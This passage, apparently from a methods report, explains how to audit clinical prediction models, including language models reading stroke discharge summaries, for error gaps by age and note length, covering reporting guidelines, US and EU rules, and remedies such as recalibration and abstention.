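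The formula does not account for differences between patients. In the five studies where error was not higher for long notes at the lengths most of them covered, the answer was in the text or already settled when the doctor wrote it, so a complicated patient need not be harder to read about. The stroke model has to predict a score three months ahead, and complications make that harder however well it reads. I therefore suspect that much of the stroke gap, if it is real, comes from the patients.

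### Changing the note and keeping the patient

To find out why error rises with note length, Liu and colleagues could run their model on several edited versions of the same 372 summaries. The patients and outcomes would be identical in every version, so only the text, or random variation between runs, could change the error.

| Version of the same summary | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, run a second time | How much the error varies by chance |
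| Repeated and templated text removed | Whether clutter does harm |
| Neutral text added, up to the length of the longest quarter | Whether length alone does harm |
| Superseded severity scores removed | Whether competing facts do harm |
| Discharge examination moved to the start, middle or end | Whether position matters |

If the MAE for the longest quarter of notes stays near 1.09 in all of these versions, the patients are the more likely explanation. If it drops towards 0.87 when the clutter or the old scores are removed, the model is misreading the notes, and editing them can fix the problem. Testing only with added neutral text is not enough, because a model that ignores filler can still use a conflicting value by mistake.

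This design also needs far fewer patients, because each one serves as their own comparison. The earlier formula for the number of patients gains a factor of 1 − r:

n = 15.7 × s² × (1 − r) ÷ d²

where r is the correlation between a patient's errors in the two versions, and s and d are the spread of the errors and the gap, as before. With s at 0.93 and r at an assumed 0.8, detecting a gap of 0.22 with 80% power takes about 56 patients, compared with 280 in each quarter for the original comparison. All 372 summaries together could reveal an average change as small as 0.09. If r were only 0.5, detecting the gap of 0.22 would take about 140 patients, still fewer than the study already has.

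## What reporting standards and rules require

An auditor who finds a gap between groups has to publish it in a form that others can check, and three things affect how this happens. A reporting guideline lists what authors should include in a paper. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that helps readers judge whether the published figures are likely to be systematically too good or too bad. A legal duty binds a hospital or manufacturer, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

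A study can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. Liu and colleagues state how many stroke patients they excluded because they had no 90-day score, which is good reporting because readers can see the problem. A reader using a risk-of-bias tool would still rate the study lower, because the missing patients may have distorted the error figures. Neither judgement determines whether a hospital would break the law by using the model for patients over 80.

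### TRIPOD+AI and its item on subgroups

Collins and colleagues developed TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, by surveying statisticians, clinicians, journal editors, patients and others. They started with 65 candidate items and dropped, merged or reworded those that fewer than 70% of respondents thought desirable or essential. The final checklist has 27 main items, divided into 52 parts. Collins and colleagues describe it as a minimum for reporting, not a test of quality, so a paper can meet every item and still describe a poor model.

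Several items matter for subgroup audits. The last column gives an example of what each could mean for a stroke model.

| Item | What authors should report | Example for a stroke audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3c | Known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups | Whether older patients get less rehabilitation |
| 6c | Treatments, and how the analysis handled them | Whether the model made its prediction before or after thrombectomy |
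| 7 | Data cleaning, and whether it was similar across groups | Whether the software shortened some patients' summaries |
| 8a | The outcome, its timing, and whether staff assessed it consistently across groups | Whether staff scored older patients by phone and younger ones in clinic |
| 10 | How the team arrived at the sample size, and why it is sufficient | Whether there are enough patients over 80 to detect a gap that matters |
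| 12f | Any updating of the model after testing, overall or for one group | Recalibration for patients over 80 |
| 14 | Any methods for making the model fairer, and the reasons for them | Extra training data from older patients |
| 20b | Patients' characteristics and missing data, with differences between key demographic groups | How many patients in each age band had no 90-day score |
| 25 | An overall interpretation, including fairness | Whether the age gap should change how doctors use the prediction |

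Under the central item, 23a, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups". The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives sex and ethnicity as examples and recommends intervals for every performance measure used, not only the main one. Age is not among the examples, but the checklist includes it in its definition of fairness, so results by age belong under this item.

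The wording lets authors decide which subgroups are "key", so a team that considers none key has nothing to report. The item doesn't require prespecified cut points, so a team can choose them after seeing the errors. Authors can also meet it by reporting an interval for each of two groups, without testing the difference between them or giving a baseline for either. Readers then have to work out approximate tests themselves, as in the stroke example earlier.

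The separate 13-item checklist for abstracts includes performance estimates with confidence intervals but does not mention subgroups. A paper could meet it by giving the stroke model's overall MAE and leaving out the larger one for patients over 80, and many clinicians read only the abstract. Liu and colleagues went beyond the checklist by mentioning the subgroups in their abstract, but they gave no figures for them. One sentence with both MAEs would have let readers judge the difference themselves.

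### TRIPOD-LLM

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models. Its checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain study designs or tasks. Under these categories, a study like the stroke audit evaluates an existing model, and its task is "outcome forecasting".

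They say that the new guideline puts more emphasis on fairness, but on subgroup results it is weaker than TRIPOD+AI.

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Whether it was similar across groups (7) | Whether it was similar across groups, institutions and collections of text (5d) |
| Patients' characteristics | Overall and by data source, with differences between demographic groups (20b) | Overall and by data source and split (16b) |
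| Sample size | The number, with a justification (10, 21) | The number (16b, 16d) |
| Performance | With confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (23a) | By prespecified metrics or human evaluation (17) |
| Interpretation | Including fairness (25) | Including fairness (19a) |

Item 17 is useful because a team that has fixed its metrics in advance cannot switch to whichever one hides a gap. But a team could meet it with a single prespecified MAE for all patients, then discuss fairness under item 19a without having published any subgroup results.

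Item 17 also refers authors to item 7a for the metrics, but 7a applies to tasks such as answering questions, summarising and translating, not to outcome forecasting. Researchers who predict disability scores therefore have to rely on item 7c, which covers evaluation metrics in general and does not mention subgroups either.

Gallifant and colleagues designed the TRIPOD-LLM guideline to be updated. An expert panel is to meet every three months to consider changes, and the current version is on a website. In a copy that researchers filled in for a 2026 paper, items 5d, 16b, 17 and 19a have the same wording as in the original.

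Researchers who test a language model on patient outcomes should use both TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models of any kind, so it applies to a language model that predicts disability. TRIPOD-LLM adds items specific to language models, such as which patients' data the team used to develop the prompts (9b) and the settings for generating text (6c).

### PROBAST+AI

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance, and distinguishes it from the imprecision of a small sample. An audit with 30 patients in its youngest group gives an imprecise estimate for that group, but the estimate is biased only if those 30 differ systematically from the patients the model is meant for.

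The tool has 34 signalling questions, 16 about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it tested the model. The reader answers each with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", or marks it as not applicable. The reader then uses the answers to rate each of four domains as low, high or unclear: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis.

Three of the questions are about whether the researchers used similar methods for all participants when defining and assessing the predictors (2.1), preprocessing the predictors (2.2), and defining and assessing the outcome (3.2). If staff assessed the outcome by phone for older patients and in clinic for younger ones, the answer to 3.2 would be "no".

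Applying the same rule to all patients can still affect some more than others. If software cuts every discharge summary at 3,000 tokens, the answer to 2.2 is "yes" because the rule is the same for everyone, but only patients with longer summaries lose text.

None of the 34 questions is specifically about whether a study reports performance by subgroup. Question 4.7 is about whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example by measuring calibration, discrimination (how well the model ranks patients) and net benefit. The tool's supplementary guidance does address subgroups, according to *PROBAST+AI*, a Chinese guide to the tool by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026). Under 4.7, readers should pay attention to performance in marginalised subgroups, which can include groups defined by age or by a health condition. Under 4.2, on sample size, they should consider that a subgroup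 may be too small even if the whole test set is large enough. Under 1.3, a study that deliberately leaves out a marginalised subgroup should get a "no".

Readers can easily overlook advice of this kind. Zou and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a model that predicts severe sepsis from the records of 461 US hospitals. They answer "no" to question 4.7 because the study reports discrimination but not calibration. Their explanation does not mention subgroup performance, so a reader who followed the example could rate a study without checking whether it was reported.

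The two papers also differ on how to combine the answers. Moons and colleagues say that a single "no" does not automatically put a whole domain at high risk of bias, while Zou and colleagues say that it does unless there is a special reason. Two careful readers could therefore give the same study different ratings, so a rating is of little use without the answers behind it.

Moons and colleagues add that subgroup estimates can mislead if the test patients do not represent the patients the hospital plans to use the model for. They think the final test of a model's fairness comes when clinicians use it in daily care.

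### Other guidelines, and document length

Collins and colleagues also list guidelines for particular kinds of study, such as CLAIM for medical imaging, DECIDE-AI for the early use of a system by clinicians, and CONSORT-AI for clinical trials. STARD-AI, which was still in preparation when they wrote, came out in 2025 and covers studies of how accurately an AI-based test detects a condition the patient already has. It would suit an audit of software that finds blocked arteries on brain scans, while TRIPOD+AI is the better fit for an audit of a model that predicts disability three months later.

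The TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM and PROBAST+AI checklists do not list document length as a subgroup. The closest items are in TRIPOD-LLM. Under item 5b, authors should describe how their data are distributed, which could include note lengths, and under item 6c they should give settings such as the maximum number of tokens. With both, a reader could work out how many notes the software had shortened, but not whether the model did worse on them. Auditors who split results by length, as Liu and colleagues did, do so on their own initiative. This takes little effort, since software can count the words in every note without new data.

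### How often studies report results by age and sex

Guidelines only help if authors follow them, and subgroup results can be rare in practice. Of 13 published evaluations of commercial AI software for reading stroke patients' brain scans, 11 fully described the patients' ages and sexes. Two gave partial results by age and by sex, and only one gave full results. That study was also the only one to give full results by ethnicity. None of the 13 described the people in the data used to train the software.

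Four of the 13 studies appeared before 2024, too early to use TRIPOD+AI, but none of the five from 2025 and 2026 gave results by age or sex. The set is small and comes from one specialty, so it cannot show how often studies of other clinical models report such results. Still, these studies show that a paper can describe its patients without reporting subgroup results. Readers who see a table of ages and sexes may assume that the researchers checked the model in each group.

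### Grading the stroke audit

Liu and colleagues did well by this standard because they reported results for 12 subgroups, but their paper is uneven on the three TRIPOD+AI items that matter most for a subgroup audit.

Liu and colleagues partly meet item 8a, which covers the outcome. They define the outcome as the mRS at a median of 90 days after discharge (range 60 to 120) and explain why they chose it, but they do not report who scored the patients or whether the procedure was the same for all age groups. The range matters because many patients are still recovering at that stage, so a patient scored on day 60 might have had a better score on day 120. If staff tended to reach older patients earlier or later than younger ones, part of the age gap could come from the timing. The median day of assessment for each age band would help to settle this.

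Liu and colleagues do not meet item 10, on sample size, because they explain how they split the data but not why 372 test patients are enough. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* states that authors should justify the sample size even if they used all the data they had. For a subgroup audit, the justification has to cover the groups as well as the whole test set. With the power calculation shown earlier, they could have known in advance that the comparison by note length was likely to be inconclusive.

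Liu and colleagues mostly meet item 23a, which covers performance by subgroup. They report MAE with a 95% confidence interval for every subgroup, but they report exact accuracy and accuracy within one point only for all patients together. They also give the number of patients in each group by sex, treatment and age, but not in each quarter of note length. Both omissions would be easy to fix.

PROBAST+AI would lead to a harsher verdict on the analysis. Zou and colleagues advise answering "no" or "probably no" to the question on missing data (4.3) if researchers excluded patients because their outcomes were missing, as happened with 64% of the original stroke patients. Under their strict rule, that answer alone would put the analysis at high risk of bias, however clearly the paper reports the exclusions.

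### A model results table

The table below shows how an auditor could report results by age and note length, using 600 invented patients. In each row, the baseline always predicts the group's median score, and the gap is the difference from the row above.

| Group | Patients | Deaths by 90 days | Median mRS (middle half) | Model's MAE (95% CI) | Baseline MAE | Gap in model's MAE (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
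| All patients | 600 | 80 | 3 (1–4) | 1.05 (0.98–1.12) | 1.60 | |
| Aged 80 or under | 400 | 40 | 2 (1–4) | 0.95 (0.86–1.04) | 1.50 | |
| Over 80 | 200 | 40 | 4 (2–5) | 1.25 (1.13–1.37) | 1.50 | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.45) |
| Shorter half of summaries | 300 | 20 | 2 (1–3) | 0.95 (0.85–1.05) | 1.33 | |
| Longer half of summaries | 300 | 60 | 4 (2–5) | 1.15 (1.05–1.25) | 1.53 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) |

Both gaps are larger than chance would easily produce, but the baseline errors suggest different explanations for them. The baseline MAE is 0.20 higher for long summaries than for short ones, and so is the model's. The model therefore improves on the baseline by 0.38 points in both halves, as expected if patients with long summaries have more varied outcomes. The baseline MAE is the same in both age groups, but the model improves on it by 0.55 points for younger patients and only 0.25 for older ones.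 The spread of outcomes therefore cannot explain the age gap, and the auditor should examine the model, its inputs and the quality of the recorded scores.

A reader could not distinguish these two situations from the model's MAE and its confidence interval alone, which are all that item 23a calls for. Item 21 of TRIPOD+AI covers the numbers of patients and deaths, and item 20b covers the spread of outcomes. Neither guideline specifically calls for a baseline in each subgroup or a confidence interval for the gap. An auditor can calculate both from the same predictions and outcomes as the MAE.

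Notes under the table should also state how many patients in each group had no recorded outcome, whether the team chose the groups and cut points before seeing the errors, and how many other comparisons it made. A column for the average signed error is worth adding if families or clinicians will act on the predictions.

### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, the most relevant rule for hospitals comes under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2026). Section 92.210 of the 2024 final rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI models and simple scoring charts (Federal Register, 2024). Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use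 inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

A model that reads discharge summaries normally receives the patient's age in the text, so a hospital would be wise to assume that the section applies to the model. The section does not set an error measure, a maximum gap between groups or an audit schedule. A subgroup audit by age is good evidence of reasonable effort, but not the only possible kind. Note length is not a protected characteristic, but a gap in error by length could still matter if the patients with long notes were mostly old or disabled.

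LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* reports that in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the provisions of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. According to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*, the other provisions remain in force, which would include the section on decision support tools.

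Another change may matter more for gaps by ethnicity. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, the unequal effects of a practice that treats everyone the same on paper, to establish discrimination under that law. Most performance gaps in prediction models are of this kind because they are unintended. Title VI does not cover age, so the change does not directly affect a hospital's duties towards patients over 80.

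Hospitals may also receive less information from the companies that supply their models. A separate 2024 rule required developers of federally certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including measures of validity and fairness. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that HHS has since loosened its certification requirements, which saves developers money but leaves health systems to build their own ways of vetting clinical AI. A hospital that wants results by age should therefore ask for them before buying a model, or be ready to produce them itself.

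The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices report performance for subgroups such as age and sex, but FDA guidance is not binding. In August 2026, the agency was still collecting opinions on generative AI, which includes the language models in this field. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had published a discussion paper, which imposes no requirements, on the technology's "unique risks" and its possible benefits for patients.

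The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making item 23a a legal requirement. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Providers must test these systems on data that suit the people the systems are meant for. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must state how well the system performs for specific groups. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Manufacturers of stroke prediction software therefore do not yet have to meet these requirements.

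## Deciding what to do about a gap

Neither the reporting guidelines nor the US rules set a maximum acceptable gap, so a hospital has to decide for itself, starting from the decision that the prediction informs. The stroke model's error is 0.40 points larger for patients over 80. An error wastes little more than a phone call if nurses use the predictions to choose whom to phone a week after discharge, but the same gap can lead to an older patient losing their independence if a rehabilitation unit uses them to ration beds. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) recommends auditing a clinical model for fairness only if people can interpret the results in light of the intervention that the model makes possible.

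### Who a palliative care model missed

In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues audited a model at the University of Pennsylvania that suggests a palliative care consultation when a patient's predicted risk of dying within six months reaches 30%. These consultations deal with symptoms and with what patients want from their care. The audit covered 41,327 adults admitted to three hospitals in 2017.

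| Group | Deaths missed | Survivors flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest quarter (under 48) | 71% | 2% | 0.80 |
| Oldest quarter (over 71) | 38% | 29% | 0.72 |
| White patients | 38% | 16% | 0.81 |
| Black patients | 43% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic patients | 60% | 9% | 0.81 |
| Medicare (mostly people over 65) | 41% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Medicaid (people on low incomes) | 57% | 5% | 0.83 |
| Highest-income areas | 31% | 18% | 0.82 |
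| Lowest-income areas | 50% | 11% | 0.80 |

Among patients who died, the younger ones were more likely to have had no consultation suggested, even though accuracy was 95% in the youngest quarter and 70% in the oldest. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would worry about the older patients instead. The published rates imply that, among 1,000 patients in each group, about 42 of the youngest and 187 of the oldest died within six months. The model would miss 30 of those deaths in the youngest group and 71 in the oldest, and it would flag 21 and 233 survivors, respectively.

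The model is reasonably well calibrated for younger patients, with an average calibration error of 0.009 in the youngest quarter compared with 0.045 in the oldest. But few of them have a risk as high as 30%, so a single threshold at that level misses most of the young patients who die. This may also explain part of the gap by race, because age had the second-largest effect in the model and Black patients were younger than white patients on average.

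Whether the hospital should act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A survivor who gets a consultation may still benefit from the conversation, while a patient the model misses may die before anyone asks about their wishes. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* describes a hospital that reasoned this way about a similar model. The hospital prioritized catching an equal share of the patients who die in each group, and before deployment it set a tolerance of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between groups. The Pennsylvania model meets this standard for Black patients compared with white patients (0.57 ÷ 0.62 = 0.92), but not for Hispanic patients compared with white patients (0.64) or for the youngest compared with the oldest (0.47). If doctors used the same scores to withhold intensive treatment, flagging survivors would be the worse mistake, and the older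 patients would need protection.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapt net benefit so that a hospital can compare it between groups:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ n

Here π is the frequency of the outcome in the group, λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents, and t is the treatment threshold. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the outcome. For a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention programme, t was 15% and λ was 0.58. With no programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. With the model, it was 9,808 and 9,435. Both groups' scores rose, and the gap shrank by 48 (95% CI 32 to 66). The result depends on λ, which came from one prevention programme and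 may differ between groups.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedy for a gap depends on whether the model is faulty or the group is harder to predict, and on why error rises with age or note length, which the checks described earlier help determine.

| What the audit found | Remedy | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks are too high or too low in the group | Recalibrate within the group | Whether the group is large enough to estimate the correction |
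| The record omits frailty or earlier disability | Add these predictors | Whether staff can record them for everyone |
| Error is still falling as training data grow | Collect more data from the group | Whether the learning curve has flattened |
| The model misreads long or cluttered notes | Restructure or shorten the input | Whether error falls for the same patients |
| The model can identify its unreliable predictions | Let it abstain | Which patients it declines, and who assesses them |
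| No available model or input does better | Show the group's error to users, or restrict the use | What those patients get instead |
| The predictions do more harm than good | Withdraw the model | Whether the previous practice was better |

### Recalibrating one group

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients older than 80, but 30 of them have the outcome. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is 25% or more, they treat none of these patients, although the group's real risk is above the threshold.

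The usual correction adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in the group:

constant = ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) − ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 0.54

Recalibration raises a predicted risk of 20% to 30%, 15% to 23%, and 10% to 16%. The hospital now treats all 100 patients. At a threshold of 25%, the harm of an unnecessary treatment counts as a third of the benefit of a necessary one, so the net benefit rises from zero to (30 − 70 ÷ 3) ÷ 100 = 0.067. Recalibrating has the same effect on treatment as leaving the scores alone and lowering this group's threshold to about 16%.

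Recalibration needs more patients than many audits have. With 100 patients, the 95% interval around an observed risk of 30% runs from 21% to 39%, so the true risk could be below the treatment threshold. With 400 patients, the interval runs from about 25.5% to 34.5%. Recalibrating with a single constant can also overcorrect for some patients. If the 30% is an average of frail patients at 45% and fit patients at 15%, recalibration leads doctors to treat fit patients who don't need it.

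Recalibration leaves the order of patients within the group unchanged, so it cannot improve the group's AUROC. For a disability score, the equivalent is to subtract the average signed error. That would help if the stroke model consistently predicts too much disability for patients over 80, but not if it predicts too much for some and too little for others.

Recalibration can also strengthen the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier. If older patients did badly because they got less rehabilitation, raising their predicted risk helps them if it leads to extra care and harms them if it leads to their exclusion from care.

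### Better inputs

If the record lacks information, recalibration can correct a group's average predicted risk but cannot separate its higher-risk members from its lower-risk ones. *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data* reports that a model predicting death within six months among cancer outpatients had an AUROC of 0.82 with hospital records alone, 0.74 with patients' own reports alone, and 0.86 with both. These figures cover all patients together, so they show that patients' reports add information but not whether they narrow an age gap.

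Less evidence supports changing how a model handles notes. Koo (2025), in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, had two language models predict next-visit diagnoses from the discharge summaries of 8,000 patients. Koo then damaged the notes by deleting laboratory values, duplicating earlier notes, swapping words that sound alike, or scrambling characters. The proposed method has the model choose broad disease categories first and specific diagnoses second, from a list shortened to 46. Koo reports that it reduces instability in subgroups when notes are damaged.

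Scrambling characters in the notes had little effect on accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of true diagnoses among the model's ten guesses was 0.363 on the original notes and 0.362 on the scrambled ones. For patients aged 18 to 40, it went from 0.4235 to 0.4238 with the full method, and from 0.417 to 0.419 without the step-by-step reasoning. The confidence interval for this group is about 0.03 wide, so these differences are too small to support any conclusion about stability. Shortening the list improved accuracy a lot (without it, the overall share fell to 0.11), but a shorter list makes the task easier whether or not the notes are scrambled.

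Koo also found that results were most stable for patients aged 61 and over and least stable for those aged 18 to 40, and attributed this to imbalance in the models' training data. Group size is a simpler explanation for much of the difference, since the study had 4,488 patients in the older group and 1,108 in the younger. A hospital that wants to shorten its notes would get better guidance from a paired test on its own patients, like the one proposed for the stroke summaries.

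### Letting the model abstain

A model that flags its unreliable predictions can withhold them and leave those patients to a clinician. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout built such a model, MedCertAIn, in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026). It predicts death in hospital from a chest X-ray and the first 48 hours of intensive care measurements. They trained it to be uncertain about 5,347 extra examples. Most were deliberately corrupted, and in the rest the X-ray and the measurements seemed to disagree.

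The model's uncertainty about a patient with predicted risk p is the entropy:

entropy = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The uncertainty score is highest, at 0.69, for a predicted risk of 50%, and falls to 0.20 for a risk of 5%. To calculate the selective AUROC, the researchers removed the most uncertain patients in steps, from none to 99%, recalculated the AUROC on the remaining patients at each step, and averaged the results. They compared MedCertAIn with MedFuse, the same kind of network without the extra training, on 1,242 test patients.

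| Age | MedFuse, AUROC | MedFuse, selective AUROC | MedCertAIn, AUROC | MedCertAIn, selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–45 | 0.803 | 0.559 | 0.824 | 0.723 |
| 45–60 | 0.788 | 0.554 | 0.811 | 0.730 |
| Over 60 | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.832 | 0.863 |

The rise in AUROC from 0.631 to 0.863 for patients over 60 comes from comparing two models that both abstain, so it doesn't measure the effect of abstaining. For MedCertAIn, abstaining raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.863 for patients over 60, but lowered it from 0.824 to 0.723 for the youngest group and from 0.811 to 0.730 for the middle one. The AUROC probably fell in those groups because nearly all the younger patients with confident predictions survive, which leaves few deaths to rank. Lechuga López and colleagues state that their results do not establish fairness.

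The table also doesn't show how many patients in each age group the model would abstain on. Older patients are more likely to have risks near 50%, so an entropy rule will tend to abstain on more of them. If the model abstains on 40% of patients over 80 and 10% of everyone else, its error on the remaining patients may look equal across age groups while the older group gets much less use from it. An audit of such a model should report the share of patients it abstains on in each group, and the hospital needs enough staff to assess those patients.

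### Warnings, restrictions and withdrawal

When no remedy narrows the gap, a hospital can show the group's error next to the prediction, for example that the stroke model is off by 1.3 points on average for patients over 80. This helps only if clinicians act differently because of it, such as by asking for a physiotherapist's assessment before they discuss the prediction with a family.

Restricting the model to groups in which it works well is safer, but everyone else loses its alerts. The Pennsylvania model catches 29% of deaths in the youngest quarter of patients. Those alerts are a gain if doctors also refer patients on their own judgement, but if doctors treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, the hospital has a good reason to switch the model off for younger patients. Withdrawing the model is right when its predictions do more harm than the practice they replaced, and the withdrawal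 can be temporary.

### The dispute over equal error

Some researchers want models to have equal error rates in every group. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue that people with similar clinical need should have similar chances of being correctly prioritised. They base this on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. On this view, a 40-year-old and an 85-year-old who will both die within six months have the same claim to a consultation.

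An AUROC within one group leaves out comparisons with patients in other groups. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the chance that a patient from one group who has the event earlier gets a higher risk score than a patient from another group who has it later. This could reveal, for example, that a model ranks young patients who die below old patients who survive.

A model generally cannot have both equal error rates and calibration across two groups unless its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both. Wang and colleagues give up calibration, partly on the grounds that a perfectly calibrated model can still put patients in a totally wrong order. That is overstated, because such a model can fail to rank patients, by giving everyone the average risk, but cannot rank them backwards. A hospital can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the risks calibrated and using a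 lower threshold for the group whose deaths the model misses.

The main objection to forcing equality is "levelling down". Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a lung cancer model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. As an example with invented numbers, if the model catches 60 of 100 cancers in Black patients and 80 of 100 in white patients, flagging more borderline Black patients might raise the 60 to 70 but lead to more unnecessary scans. If any further increase would cause too many false alarms, the only way left to equalise the figures is to flag fewer white patients, which would miss 10 more of their cancers without helping any Black patient.

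Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap closed partly because results worsened for the better-served group. The software does this because changing borderline cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. Reports usually give only the difference between groups, which hides the loss. The researchers propose setting a minimum for every group instead, such as catching at least 70% of cancers, and using equality measures only to diagnose problems. In the diabetes study, referring a random 5% of people to the prevention programme similarly narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 25 per 10,000 but left both groups worse off.

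Medical evidence also favours adjusting a model after training over building equality into its training. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that adding fairness goals to training typically did not improve performance or net benefit. They recommend looking for the best-fitting, well-calibrated model for each subgroup.

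The levelling-down objection is decisive when the worse-served group gains nothing, but weaker when the groups must share a single model or a limited number of places. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses the case where rules require one model for everyone. If each group has the lower error under its own best model, the model that equalises their errors lies between those two, so moving towards it helps one group at the other's expense. Limited places create the same trade-off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined a lung cancer programme that could scan only 3% of people. Different ways of allocating the scans changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000, but the overall benefit by at most 0.8. Giving priority to the deprived group in that programme therefore reduces the benefit to others only slightly.

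Requiring equal accuracy can also backfire because of how doctors use the model. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyzes this in theory, assuming that doctors care about both their patients and payment for using AI. Under those assumptions, the requirement can harm disadvantaged patients even if the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the model for them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes a reply to all these objections, which is that an unequal model calls for better data, not worse predictions. The reply is sound if better data exist, but a hospital still has to choose what to do until it gets them.

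### Using age in the correction

Recalibrating for patients over 80 can give two people with otherwise identical records different predicted risks because one is 79 and the other is 81. The objection is that age is a proxy for frailty, so a fit 85-year-old gets a prediction meant for frailer people. US law also requires hospitals to look for discrimination risks from inputs that measure age.

Leaving out a characteristic can also do harm, and the best evidence for this concerns ethnicity. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that when a diabetes model omits race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening expected to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients get one expected to do them more harm than good. In the study by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, leaving out ethnicity removed 32 of the Asian group's 55 points of benefit per 10,000.

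Developers often treat age differently from race. *Predicting Patient Mortality for Earlier Palliative Care Identification in Medicare Advantage Plans* describes a model for people aged 65 and over. Its two most influential inputs are age and sex, but it leaves out race and ethnicity and uses a measure of social deprivation instead. The reasoning is that death becomes more likely with age, whereas social conditions may account for much of the difference in mortality between ethnic groups.

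The hospital can test whether to correct the stroke model by age or by frailty. It can record frailty and earlier disability for a sample of patients, add them to the model, and see whether age still improves the predictions. If it doesn't, the correction should use frailty. Until then, correcting by age is better than leaving a known error in place, as long as the hospital checks the corrected risks separately for fit and frail patients.

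### Auditing again after deployment

A gap can open or close after a hospital starts using a model. In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained three models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, using operations that US veterans' hospitals performed in 2013. They then tested the models every quarter until 2023, on nearly 1.6 million further operations. They tested each model both unchanged and recalibrated whenever its overall calibration slipped.

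In the unchanged models, the accuracy gap between men and women grew for all three outcomes. Recalibration brought the gap back to about its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. Recalibration also improved pneumonia predictions for both Black and white patients but did not close the accuracy gap that had opened between them.

The gap alone is also misleading for the pneumonia model's calibration. Calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap narrowed although neither group's predictions improved. Recalibration then helped men more than women, which left a wider gap than in the unchanged model. An alarm based only on the gap would have missed the decline and gone off after the recalibration. A monitoring report should give each group's error as well as the difference.

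A new audit is needed when the patients, the way notes are written or the model changes. The patients changed early in the covid-19 pandemic, when alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% and the hospital temporarily switched it off. If a hospital starts using AI to draft discharge summaries, a patient whose summary would have been in the shortest quarter may get one in the longest quarter, even though the illness is the same. The model can change when a supplier replaces the language model behind a product. Before the switch, the hospital can compare the old and new versions on the same stored summaries.

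Small groups limit how often an audit is worth repeating. By the formula used earlier, detecting a gap of 0.40 in the stroke model takes about 85 patients over 80 and about 85 younger ones. A hospital that gets 90-day scores for 20 patients over 80 each quarter would need about a year to collect enough, so a quarterly report on that group would mostly reflect chance. The hospital could instead combine the last four quarters and report the result with its interval.

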